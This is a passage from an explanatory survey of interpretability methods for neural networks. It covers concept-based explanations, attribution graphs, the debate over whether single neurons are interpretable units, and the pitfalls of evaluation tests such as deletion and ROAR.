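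- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction, whatever happens to the other concepts. In the example, the head is one such set and the feet are another.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction. Here it is the head and feet together.

"Minimal" means that no smaller set within the set would do.

To remove a concept, Canizales and colleagues need its direction in the network's activations, which they get using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They average CLIP's representations of several captions that mention the concept, and use a linear map to convert between CLIP's representations and those of the network they are studying. This requires no photographs labelled with the concept.

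They compare three erasure methods, including a new one that sets the strength of the erased concepts to zero without changing the strength of the others. Suppose the activations are (3, 4), the direction for "head" is (1, 0) and the direction for "person" is (0.6, 0.8). The strengths are 3 for "head" and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for "person". Simply removing the "head" component gives (0, 4), which also lowers "person" to 3.2. The new method gives (0, 6.25), which keeps "person" at 5 but exaggerates the second activation to compensate for losing the first.

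Another method rebuilds the activations from a small number of concepts, leaving out any that are to be erased. For the network VGG19, rebuilding them often changed the prediction even when no concept was erased, and the researchers stopped using the method on that network.

Checking whether a set of concepts is sufficient in principle requires testing it with every combination of the remaining concepts. With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, testing "head" alone would take $2^{299}$ checks, or about $10^{90}$. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one check by assuming that the network is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never turns the prediction away from the original one. If "head" preserves the prediction when every other concept is erased, it must then preserve it whichever of them are restored.

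This assumption can fail. Imagine a detector that outputs "pedestrian" if it finds a head, unless it also finds a billboard and no feet. For a photograph with a head, a billboard and feet, the output is "pedestrian". Keeping only the head gives the same output, so the head passes the single check. But keeping the head and the billboard changes the output, so the head is not sufficient.

To see how often this happens, the researchers took sets that had passed and restored up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the network and the type of image. Some reported sets therefore stop being sufficient when other concepts are restored. Minimal sets whose erasure changes a prediction do not have this problem. If erasing only part of a set changes the prediction, the set is not minimal, so every member of a minimal set must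 be erased to change the prediction. Canizales and colleagues prove that the single check is correct for these sets without the assumption.

The number of explanations can be overwhelming. For photographs that a ResNet18 correctly classified as cars, one search found an average of about 550 sufficient sets and 1,600 prediction-changing sets per photograph. But many sets recurred across images. In each of the four groups of images that the researchers examined most closely, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer sets that together covered every image in the group.

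Some of the common sets look sensible, such as "harbour" for a ship, although this describes the setting rather than the ship. Others are strange, such as the set "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", which was one of the five most common for ships in another classifier. The classifier may respond to something sausage-shaped, or the direction for "sausage" may overlap with that of a more relevant concept. The method cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it derives its directions from captions rather than from what the network has learned.

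### Building concepts into the network

Researchers can train a network to use concepts instead of looking for them in a finished network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this with interchange interventions, which replace some of the network's activations on one input with those from another. It trains the network to give the output that a chosen causal model predicts after the corresponding swap.

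The best-known approach is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One part of the network predicts a list of labelled concepts from the image, and another predicts the class from that list alone. A user can change "has crest" from present to absent and see how the predicted species changes. This intervention is simple and exact because the image affects the output only through the concepts.

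In an ordinary bottleneck, every concept affects the output directly. If a driving model has concepts for "rain" and "wet road", switching on "rain" leaves "wet road" unchanged. In 2025, De Felice and colleagues and Dominici and colleagues published versions in which some concepts can influence others. There, switching on "rain" could also make "wet road" more likely and change the output through it. The effect then depends on whether the model has the right causal links between concepts, which is hard to establish from data alone, since rain and wet roads would be correlated whichever caused the other.

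A bottleneck guarantees that the prediction depends on the listed concepts, but not that it depends on them sensibly. A model could correctly detect a bird's crest and still base its prediction on small variations in the values for concepts absent from the image.

### CCW-Net: training concepts to carry the effect

Rountree and colleagues try to prevent this with the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net). They freeze a trained network's weights and replace its final layers with an encoder and a head. The encoder turns the last internal representation into one vector per concept. Each vector's length, between 0 and 1, shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can describe how the concept appears. The head combines the vectors into an output. It has no constant terms in the relevant steps, so a vector of zeros adds nothing to the combination.

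Besides learning the task and the concept labels, the wrapper learns from three causal losses. Let $M$ be the set of concept vectors for an input, $h(M)$ the output, $h(0)$ the output when every vector is zero, and $Y$ the correct output. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change from $h(0)$ when only concept $j$ has its actual value. The losses are averages over the training data of

$$L_{\text{nec}} = \sum_{j \text{ absent}} \|h(M \text{ with } j \text{ switched on}) - h(M)\|^2$$

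$$L_{\text{suf}} = \Big\|h(0) + \sum_{j \text{ present}} \Delta_j - Y\Big\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{ind}} = \Big\|h(M) - h(0) - \sum_j \Delta_j\Big\|^2$$

The necessity loss penalises absent concepts that could affect the output. The sufficiency loss requires the concepts that are present to produce the correct output alone. The independence loss requires the concepts' separate effects to add up to the total effect. An optional fourth loss prevents one concept from accounting for the whole effect when several are present.

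One task is to control an aircraft that follows another, with the concepts "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". Suppose the aircraft should be in lead pursuit and climbing, and the correct command is 0.7. The output is 0.1 with every vector at zero, "lead pursuit" alone raises it by 0.3, and "climb" alone raises it by 0.2. Adding the two effects to 0.1 gives 0.6, so the sufficiency loss is $(0.6 - 0.7)^2 = 0.01$. If the output with both concepts is 0.7, the independence loss is also 0.01. If switching on "dive" lowers that output to 0.4, the necessity loss is 0.09.

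This is an unusual meaning of "necessity". A head is normally called necessary if removing it changes the prediction, whereas this loss discourages a change when someone adds an absent concept. The loss also conflicts with a user's possible expectation that switching on "dive" should make the aircraft behave differently.

Rountree and colleagues evaluate the wrapper with a measure that does not reuse these losses. They find similar test inputs whose labels differ in one respect, such as climbing or diving, and swap the concept vectors between them one group at a time. They record how far each remaining concept moves the output, then calculate the share of this movement that comes from concepts that are present. For birds, which have too many concepts for such comparisons, they set each concept to absent in turn and measure the change in the output.

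| Task | Concepts present per input | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without causal losses | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 2 of 4 | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% (wrapper with one number per concept) |
| Car racing | 1 of 3 | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% (same wrapper) |
| Bird species | about 7 of 112 | – | 91.3% | 41.6% (concept bottleneck) |

All these models predict their concepts accurately. On the birds, CCW-Net predicted 99.6% of the concept labels correctly and the bottleneck 97.7%, though the underlying network had been trained on about 80% of the test images. The earlier wrapper's shares on the other two tasks are what we would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts. These results are good evidence that a model can predict concepts correctly without basing its output on the ones it reports.

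Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its design. The causal losses add about six percentage points for aircraft and two for car racing, and Rountree and colleagues did not use them for birds. The bird test also favours the design, because CCW-Net already represents an absent concept with a vector close to zero, so setting that vector to zero changes little.

It is also debatable whether absent concepts should have no effect. The lack of a crest can be a good reason to rule out a cardinal, so some of the 58.4% of the bottleneck's effect that came from absent concepts reflects legitimate evidence.

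Other experiments show that the link between a concept's name and its effect can be fragile. When the researchers added a placebo concept to the aircraft task, it accounted for 98% of the effect without the causal losses and 28% with them, a large improvement but still a lot for a concept that should not matter. A likely reason is that the concept labels constrain only the length of each vector, so its direction can carry unrelated information. In a larger version of the model, the concepts that were present accounted for 97.3% of the effect. Mislabelling 10% of the concept data lowered this share to 71.6% but hardly changed concept accuracy.

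Performance can also suffer. In car racing, the CCW-Net in the table had a mean squared error of 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier wrapper, although both could complete the track. A version with 16 numbers per concept reduced the error to about 0.003, but the share carried by the right concept fell to 72%.

All these effects apply to the trained wrapper, which lacks the original network's final layers. Those layers may have used the internal representation quite differently. For example, even if the wrapper classifies a bird by its crest, the original network may have relied on its plumage. CCW-Net can therefore explain a decision only if people use the wrapper to make it.

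### Attribution graphs for language models

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced a counterpart for language models, the attribution graph, in *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The graph shows how concepts inside a model lead to its next word for one prompt.

To build the graph, the researchers train a substitute for part of each layer. The substitute is similar to a sparse autoencoder and approximates the layer's output using a small number of active features, many of which people can name. The features become the points of the graph, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the output. The researchers hold fixed the model's attention pattern, which determines which earlier words each word draws on. The contributions then add up, so the researchers can calculate the value of every arrow directly.

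In one example, researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The resulting graph included a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Because this path runs through the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed the features' activity in the original model and checked whether later features and the answer changed as the graph predicted. In the same kind of test as the swap in the addition example, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result fits a two-step process in which the model finds the state and then its capital.

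The graphs do not explain the model's attention patterns, and they contain error terms for what the features do not capture. The researchers reported that their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

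## Is a single neuron a concept?

Anthropic built its attribution graphs from learned features because many researchers doubt that a network's own neurons are sensible units to explain. This doubt affects all three families of methods, since each needs a unit to work on. If the pedestrian detector's supposed head unit also responds to car wheels, activation maximisation, deconvolution and ablation can each work as intended and still mislead someone who calls the unit "head".

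### One layer, many possible units

The pair of cancelling layers that Harradon and colleagues described is one case of a general rule. Suppose a layer outputs the activations $h$ and the next layer multiplies them by a matrix of weights, $W$. For any matrix $M$ with an inverse $M^{-1}$,

$$Wh = (WM^{-1})(Mh)$$

A network that computes $Mh$ and then applies $WM^{-1}$ gives the same outputs as one that applies $W$ directly to $h$, but its units are different. Suppose the original units respond to heads and to feet, and $M$ takes their sum and difference. One new unit then responds to both heads and feet, and the other rises with heads and falls with feet. We cannot tell from the network's outputs which pair of units to name. Each such choice of coordinates is a basis, and the neuron basis has one coordinate for each neuron.

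### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers have also found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

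The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap. For example, three concepts can share two activations if A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). Neither activation then belongs to a single concept. To read a concept's strength, the next layer multiplies the activations by the concept's direction and adds up the products, and a ReLU sets negative results to 0. When only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and their readings are only 0.5 each, so the scheme works best when few concepts are present at once.

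*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two terms that people often treat as the same. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. The sum-and-difference units above are polysemantic without superposition, because they store two concepts in two units.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the cause, researchers need to recover the hidden directions. Harradon and colleagues' autoencoders looked for a small number of concepts. A sparse autoencoder instead allows many more features than the layer has activations, often several times as many, but lets only a few be active at once. It turns the activations $x$ into feature strengths $f$ and then reconstructs them:

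$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The $b$ terms are constants, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. In the standard version, training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, where the second term penalises the total strength of the features. When several descriptions fit equally well, this term favours the one with the lowest total strength. In the example with three concepts, the activations (1, 0) could mean A at strength 1, or A at 2 with B and C at 1 each, since B and C together cancel one A. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first description and $4\lambda$ for the second.

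Sparse autoencoders also have faults, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Their reconstruction is imperfect, so any explanation contains uninterpretable error terms. One concept can split into several features, and a specific feature can absorb part of a general one, so the general feature no longer responds to everything it should. Learned features can therefore be polysemantic too.

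In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, then used another language model to describe the features and score the descriptions. The features scored about as well as those from trained models. This can happen because a random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. A good interpretability score therefore cannot show that a network has learned a concept. Similarly, guided backpropagation can produce a clear image of a cat from a network that has learned nothing.

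### What the ReLU does to the choice of basis

The identity $Wh = (WM^{-1})(Mh)$ holds because no operation comes between $M^{-1}$ and $M$, so they cancel. A ReLU between them can change the result. Suppose two neurons receive 3 and −1, which a ReLU turns into 3 and 0. If we take the sum and difference before the ReLU, we get 2 and 4. The ReLU leaves these unchanged, and converting back gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0. The results differ because a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on which coordinates we use.

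For this reason, researchers call the neuron basis privileged. A network can cut off weak evidence for heads in one step if a single neuron represents them. If the concept is spread over several neurons, each ReLU cuts off a different part of it. This makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons, but does not guarantee that it will.

In a language model, these neurons sit inside blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each neuron reads from the residual stream, a running sum of what earlier parts of the model have computed. It applies a nonlinear function to get its activation, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, back to the stream. The stream is only a sum, so its coordinates don't have the special status that neurons have.

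In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also notes that one method of decomposing MLPs found fewer active components than there are neurons. A toy model seemed to be a counterexample because it appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage disappeared without the mixing.

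### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons are practical units for explaining behaviour. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for how a model does a task. The task was to continue phrases such as "The parents" with the right form of a verb, and they measured the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated

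$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

where $m$ is the difference in scores and "none" means that every unit is at its average. If the whole model prefers "are" by 4, the circuit alone by 3.8, and the fully averaged model by 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but averages the circuit and keeps everything else. Its ideal value is 0, since the preference should vanish without the circuit.

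In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures, and sparse autoencoder features did no better. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output instead of its neurons' activations. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the output. If the activation is 5 and the vector is (0.2, −0.4, 0.6), the neuron adds (1, −2, 3), so one active neuron appears as three active coordinates. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's influence, based on a single backward pass through a simplified model, removed the remaining difference between neurons and autoencoder features.

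Verb agreement is a narrow task, and a short list of neurons is not yet a list of concepts. Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's Dallas example. Small sets of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the model's answer. This supports treating neurons as building blocks, though a reasoning step corresponded to a group of neurons rather than a single one.

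### Did researchers misread the neurons?

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks it was a mistake. One published example was a circuit in GoogLeNet in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The researchers had assumed that later neurons would read out the combination, but Cammarata reports that none do.

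GoogLeNet's last layer had seemed especially incoherent, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata mainly blames the architecture, which made the late layers overflow, and says that weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, the small versions should have mixed more unrelated concepts because they had less space, but they had coarser concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

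A neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two poles, one for each sign. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many poles that seem to mix unrelated patterns developed by extending an earlier pattern during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The texts that activate this neuron look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know this history.

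Cammarata admits that the 90% depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as "one thing". A stricter judge might decide that the "do it yourself" neuron responds to two things. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how related a neuron's responses are than of how many there are.

### Predicting a neuron and reading its output

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones it affects, and grouped its activations into "modes" with similar circuits. Most neurons had a single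 mode or one dominant mode. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, had already used circuits to divide polysemantic neurons into purer features.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. Given only a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. But the passages it had to rule out were random texts, so a description of a neuron for Colorado could score well without distinguishing Colorado from Utah. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is activation maximisation for text, guided by a written hypothesis instead of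 the gradient. Tigges and colleagues still regard some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

Most earlier evidence against treating single neurons as concepts concerned what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what they contribute. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both, though someone who compared only the inputs might call it polysemantic. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John".

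Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' fixed vectors with the J-lens, which reads out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers by averaging gradients over many positions in text. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions corrupt the lens's average, which can make its output noisy.

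The 1% figure also doesn't show how later layers use a contribution. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still described neurons as polysemantic because each activation contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context. Both descriptions can be right if "John" is used in one calculation about software and another about the Bible. Facts are also still spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

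In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### Replies on scale, data and definitions

A pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the ablation test to 23 open models. They measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, the necessary share fell as the models grew, for instance from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number of neurons rose:

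| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are far above the 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits because they count the neurons needed to preserve everything the model predicts, while the circuits preserve only one preference. Explaining a single answer may therefore be manageable even if explaining the whole model is not. inneratom-ai also found that the original test had left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model needs to keep about 12% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

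In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used and suggests harder ones, including nonsense, patterns a model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to bypass the model's safety training. The author proposes a sensible minimum standard: an explanation should predict behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

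*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks GoogLeNet's cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, but neither "cat" nor "car" describes it, and someone still has to discover the V shape. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the post is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall understanding of the field. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

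Sparse autoencoders and TCAV both treat a direction, rather than a neuron, as a concept, but this definition has its own problem. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. These results show that a direction need not have one meaning at every strength, and the same applies to the fixed vector that a neuron adds. However, Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, so the results do not show that ordinary directions do.

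### Choosing a unit for each method

Activation maximisation shows what excites a unit, so it could not reveal that the "John" neuron contributes "John", which it does through its negative activations. A neuron whose activation can be negative also needs a search for the minimum, and a neuron with several modes needs several searches. The finding that strong activations have most of the effect is encouraging for the method, although an optimised input can activate a neuron much more strongly than any natural input does. Polysemantic neurons are a reason to maximise a sparse autoencoder's features instead, which is just as easy.

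With deconvolution, the response shown depends on the photograph. A cat photograph would produce a projection of a cat's face, without showing that the neuron also responds to cars. Comparing projections from cat and car photographs might reveal a shared V shape, provided the layer is early enough for the projection to depend on the neuron. When a concept is spread over several feature maps, as Xie and colleagues suspected, a projection from one map shows only part of it.

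A causal concept model depends most on what units contribute to the network's predictions. Suppose a neuron responds to cats' faces and car fronts, and raises the scores for both "cat" and "car". Setting it to zero in a photograph of a cat on a car bonnet lowers both scores. If the neuron were labelled "cat face", the model would wrongly imply that the network needs the cat to recognise the car. Using the network's own neurons avoids the reconstruction errors of an autoencoder, but Harradon and colleagues' kind of model cannot handle many of them. If 200 two-valued neurons pointed directly to the output, the output's probability table would need $2^{200}$ rows, or about $10^{60}$. Researchers would have to group the neurons first, then check each group as they would a single neuron.

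## Why are these methods hard to compare?

The three methods are hard to compare because they produce different kinds of output, even when researchers use them to explain the same part of a network. For a pedestrian detector, activation maximisation might produce a synthetic picture of a head, and deconvolution a sketch of one woman's hair and shoulder. A causal concept model produces a number, such as the effect of 0.097 that Harradon and colleagues reported for a person's outline. No common scale can rank these outputs, so researchers need a further test that they can apply to all three methods.

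### Different questions

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, warn that two methods may be presented as addressing the same problem but answer "very different questions". They separate explanations of processing, which account for why an input led to an output, from explanations of representation, which describe what information a network contains. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a distinction much like the one between local and global explanations, grouping gradient-based pictures with the local kind and feature visualisation with the global kind.

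Two methods can both be right and still seem to conflict because they measure different things. If a pedestrian detector has a unit that responds to heads but doesn't affect the pedestrian score, activation maximisation produces an image of a head for that unit, while a causal concept model reports an effect of zero. Anyone who reads both results as answers to "does the detector use heads?" will think one method has failed.

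One method can also provide information that another cannot. In Harradon and colleagues' table, the concept with the largest effect (0.175) has no name or picture. An image optimised by activation maximisation might suggest what the concept responds to, but that method could not have measured the effect.

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by their purpose, what they explain, the form of their output and how they derive it. The last criterion follows Pearl's three levels of explanation. Our three families share a purpose, since all can explain a network that is already trained, but they differ in the other respects.

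### No answer key

These methods are hard to compare because nobody has a list of the concepts that a trained network uses, whereas a classifier can easily be graded against photographs that people have labelled. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if we knew what mattered to a network's predictions, we would not need a method to estimate it.

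Researchers often use human annotations as a substitute for knowing what the network relies on. For example, they check whether a pedestrian detector's heatmap falls inside an outline that someone drew around the pedestrian. But the outline shows what the detector should rely on, which may differ from what it does rely on. If the detector relies on the pavement, a heatmap that correctly marks the pavement gets a low score. A useless method that always marks the centre of the image can score well, because photographers tend to put the subject there.

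Another substitute is to plant a known answer in the training data, as Kim and colleagues did when they trained networks on photographs with reliable or random captions. This gives a much better test, but a method that finds a planted caption may still miss a concept that a network learned without one. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), when the true answers are unknown, most measures show only roughly how a method compares with others, not how good it is.

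### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, stress that these two properties need not go together. They illustrate the problem with four cases, which look like this for the pedestrian detector:

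| What the detector relies on | What the heatmap marks | How it looks | Is it faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | The person | Convincing | Yes |
| The pavement | The person | Convincing | No |
| The pavement | The pavement | Wrong | Yes |
| The person | The pavement | Wrong | No |

Someone who sees only the heatmap cannot tell the first case from the second, or the third from the fourth. The second case is the most dangerous, because a bad explanation hides a bad detector.

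Guided backpropagation can produce a clear picture of a cat from a network with random weights, so a picture's clarity is not evidence that it is faithful to the network. A printout of every calculation behind a classification would be completely faithful, but nobody could read it. According to Gilpin and colleagues, ResNet, a common image classifier, has about 50 million learned values and performs about 10 billion operations per image.

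Most useful explanations fall between these extremes, so a comparison at a single level of detail can mislead. Human judges may rate a short explanation above a long one only because people prefer simple descriptions. Gilpin and colleagues warn that relying on such judgements could lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They recommend measuring how a method's accuracy changes as its explanations become more detailed.

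### Scores that favour one method

If researchers score each method by how strongly its picture activates the unit, activation maximisation will usually beat deconvolution, since it searches for exactly that. A causal concept model has the advantage if they instead score each method by how well it predicts the effects of ablation, because researchers fit it to records of such effects. A measure may not be a good test of a method that was designed or fitted to do well on it. Dembinsky and colleagues raise the same concern about other explanation methods that optimise a measure while producing the explanation.

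A test can also favour one method in ways that are harder to spot. A popular test of heatmaps, called deletion, removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and records how quickly the class score falls. The researcher has to choose what replaces each removed pixel. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this choice can determine which method scores best, even for a model that only adds up weighted pixels.

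For example, suppose the score is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the pixels are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$:

| Replacement | Change from altering $x_1$ | Change from altering $x_2$ | More important pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pixel to zero | 3 | 5 | $x_2$ |
| Add random noise between 0 and 1 | 1.5 on average | 0.5 on average | $x_1$ |

The best ranking of pixels depends on how the pixels are changed. If a pixel is set to zero, the size of the change in the output is the weight times the pixel's value, so the best ranking comes from the gradient multiplied by the input. If noise is added instead, the size of the change depends only on the weight, so the best ranking comes from the gradient alone.

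Picard and colleagues found the same instability in a real network. They tested over 15 methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the methods' ranking depended heavily on which pixel values replaced the removed ones. The opposite test, insertion, starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels and restores the most important original pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the score accumulated while the image still looked very unlike a photograph.

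To get a better replacement, researchers used the activation maximisation method MACO to search for an image that produces activations close to zero in the network's second-to-last layer, rather than one that maximises a unit. This removed information with less distortion than existing replacements did. However, MACO itself needs evaluation, so any flaw in its visualisations could affect the scores of the other methods it is used to evaluate.

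### Unfamiliar inputs and ROAR

Tests that remove pixels can also mislead, because a photograph covered in grey dots resembles nothing in the training data. A network may misclassify it because it looks strange, not because the missing pixels were important.

Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

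Their remedy is a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the altered test photographs. A larger fall means a better ranking.

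The first test used artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. The ranking was deliberately the worst possible, with the 12 useless features first. Removing features in this order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, as if the ranking were good. When the model was retrained, accuracy did not fall until the removal reached the informative features.

On three datasets of real images, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image, was no better than random. Two variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance. The ROAR study did not test the deconvnet.

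One objection to ROAR is that it tests a new network instead of the one researchers wanted to explain. Suppose the original detector relies only on heads, and a faithful explanation ranks the head pixels first. When the heads are removed, the new network can learn to recognise feet, so its accuracy barely falls and the faithful explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information is a problem, and recommend removing different amounts of pixels, since accuracy should drop sharply once no redundant information is left. They also argue that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels very probably mattered to the original network.

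Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, challenge that last argument. They construct an example with two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, in which the correct label is the value of the first. One explanation marks whichever pixel the model treats as important, which is the first pixel half the time and the second otherwise. Removing the marked pixel therefore destroys the label information only half the time. Another explanation always marks the first pixel, so it contains no information about the model, but it gets the better ROAR score because removing that pixel always destroys the label information.

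Song and colleagues also found that the shape of the removed region affects a retrained network's accuracy, even when the region is chosen without any knowledge of the network. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 28% after removing half of each image as one random rectangle, and 71% after removing half the pixels at random positions. A large hole destroys more information than scattered dots because the network can use the neighbours of a missing dot.

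ROAR may therefore reward smooth heatmaps, which lead it to remove pixels in blocks. To test this, Song and colleagues blurred the heatmaps from several methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved scores in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant designed to correct a different bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported that smoothing one method's heatmaps raised its score to the level of its best competitors.

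This finding could partly explain Hooker and colleagues' results. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. These two methods may have scored best because they identified the important pixels more accurately, but making bigger holes in the images may also have raised their scores. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth the heatmaps are alongside the ROAR scores, rather than abandoning ROAR.

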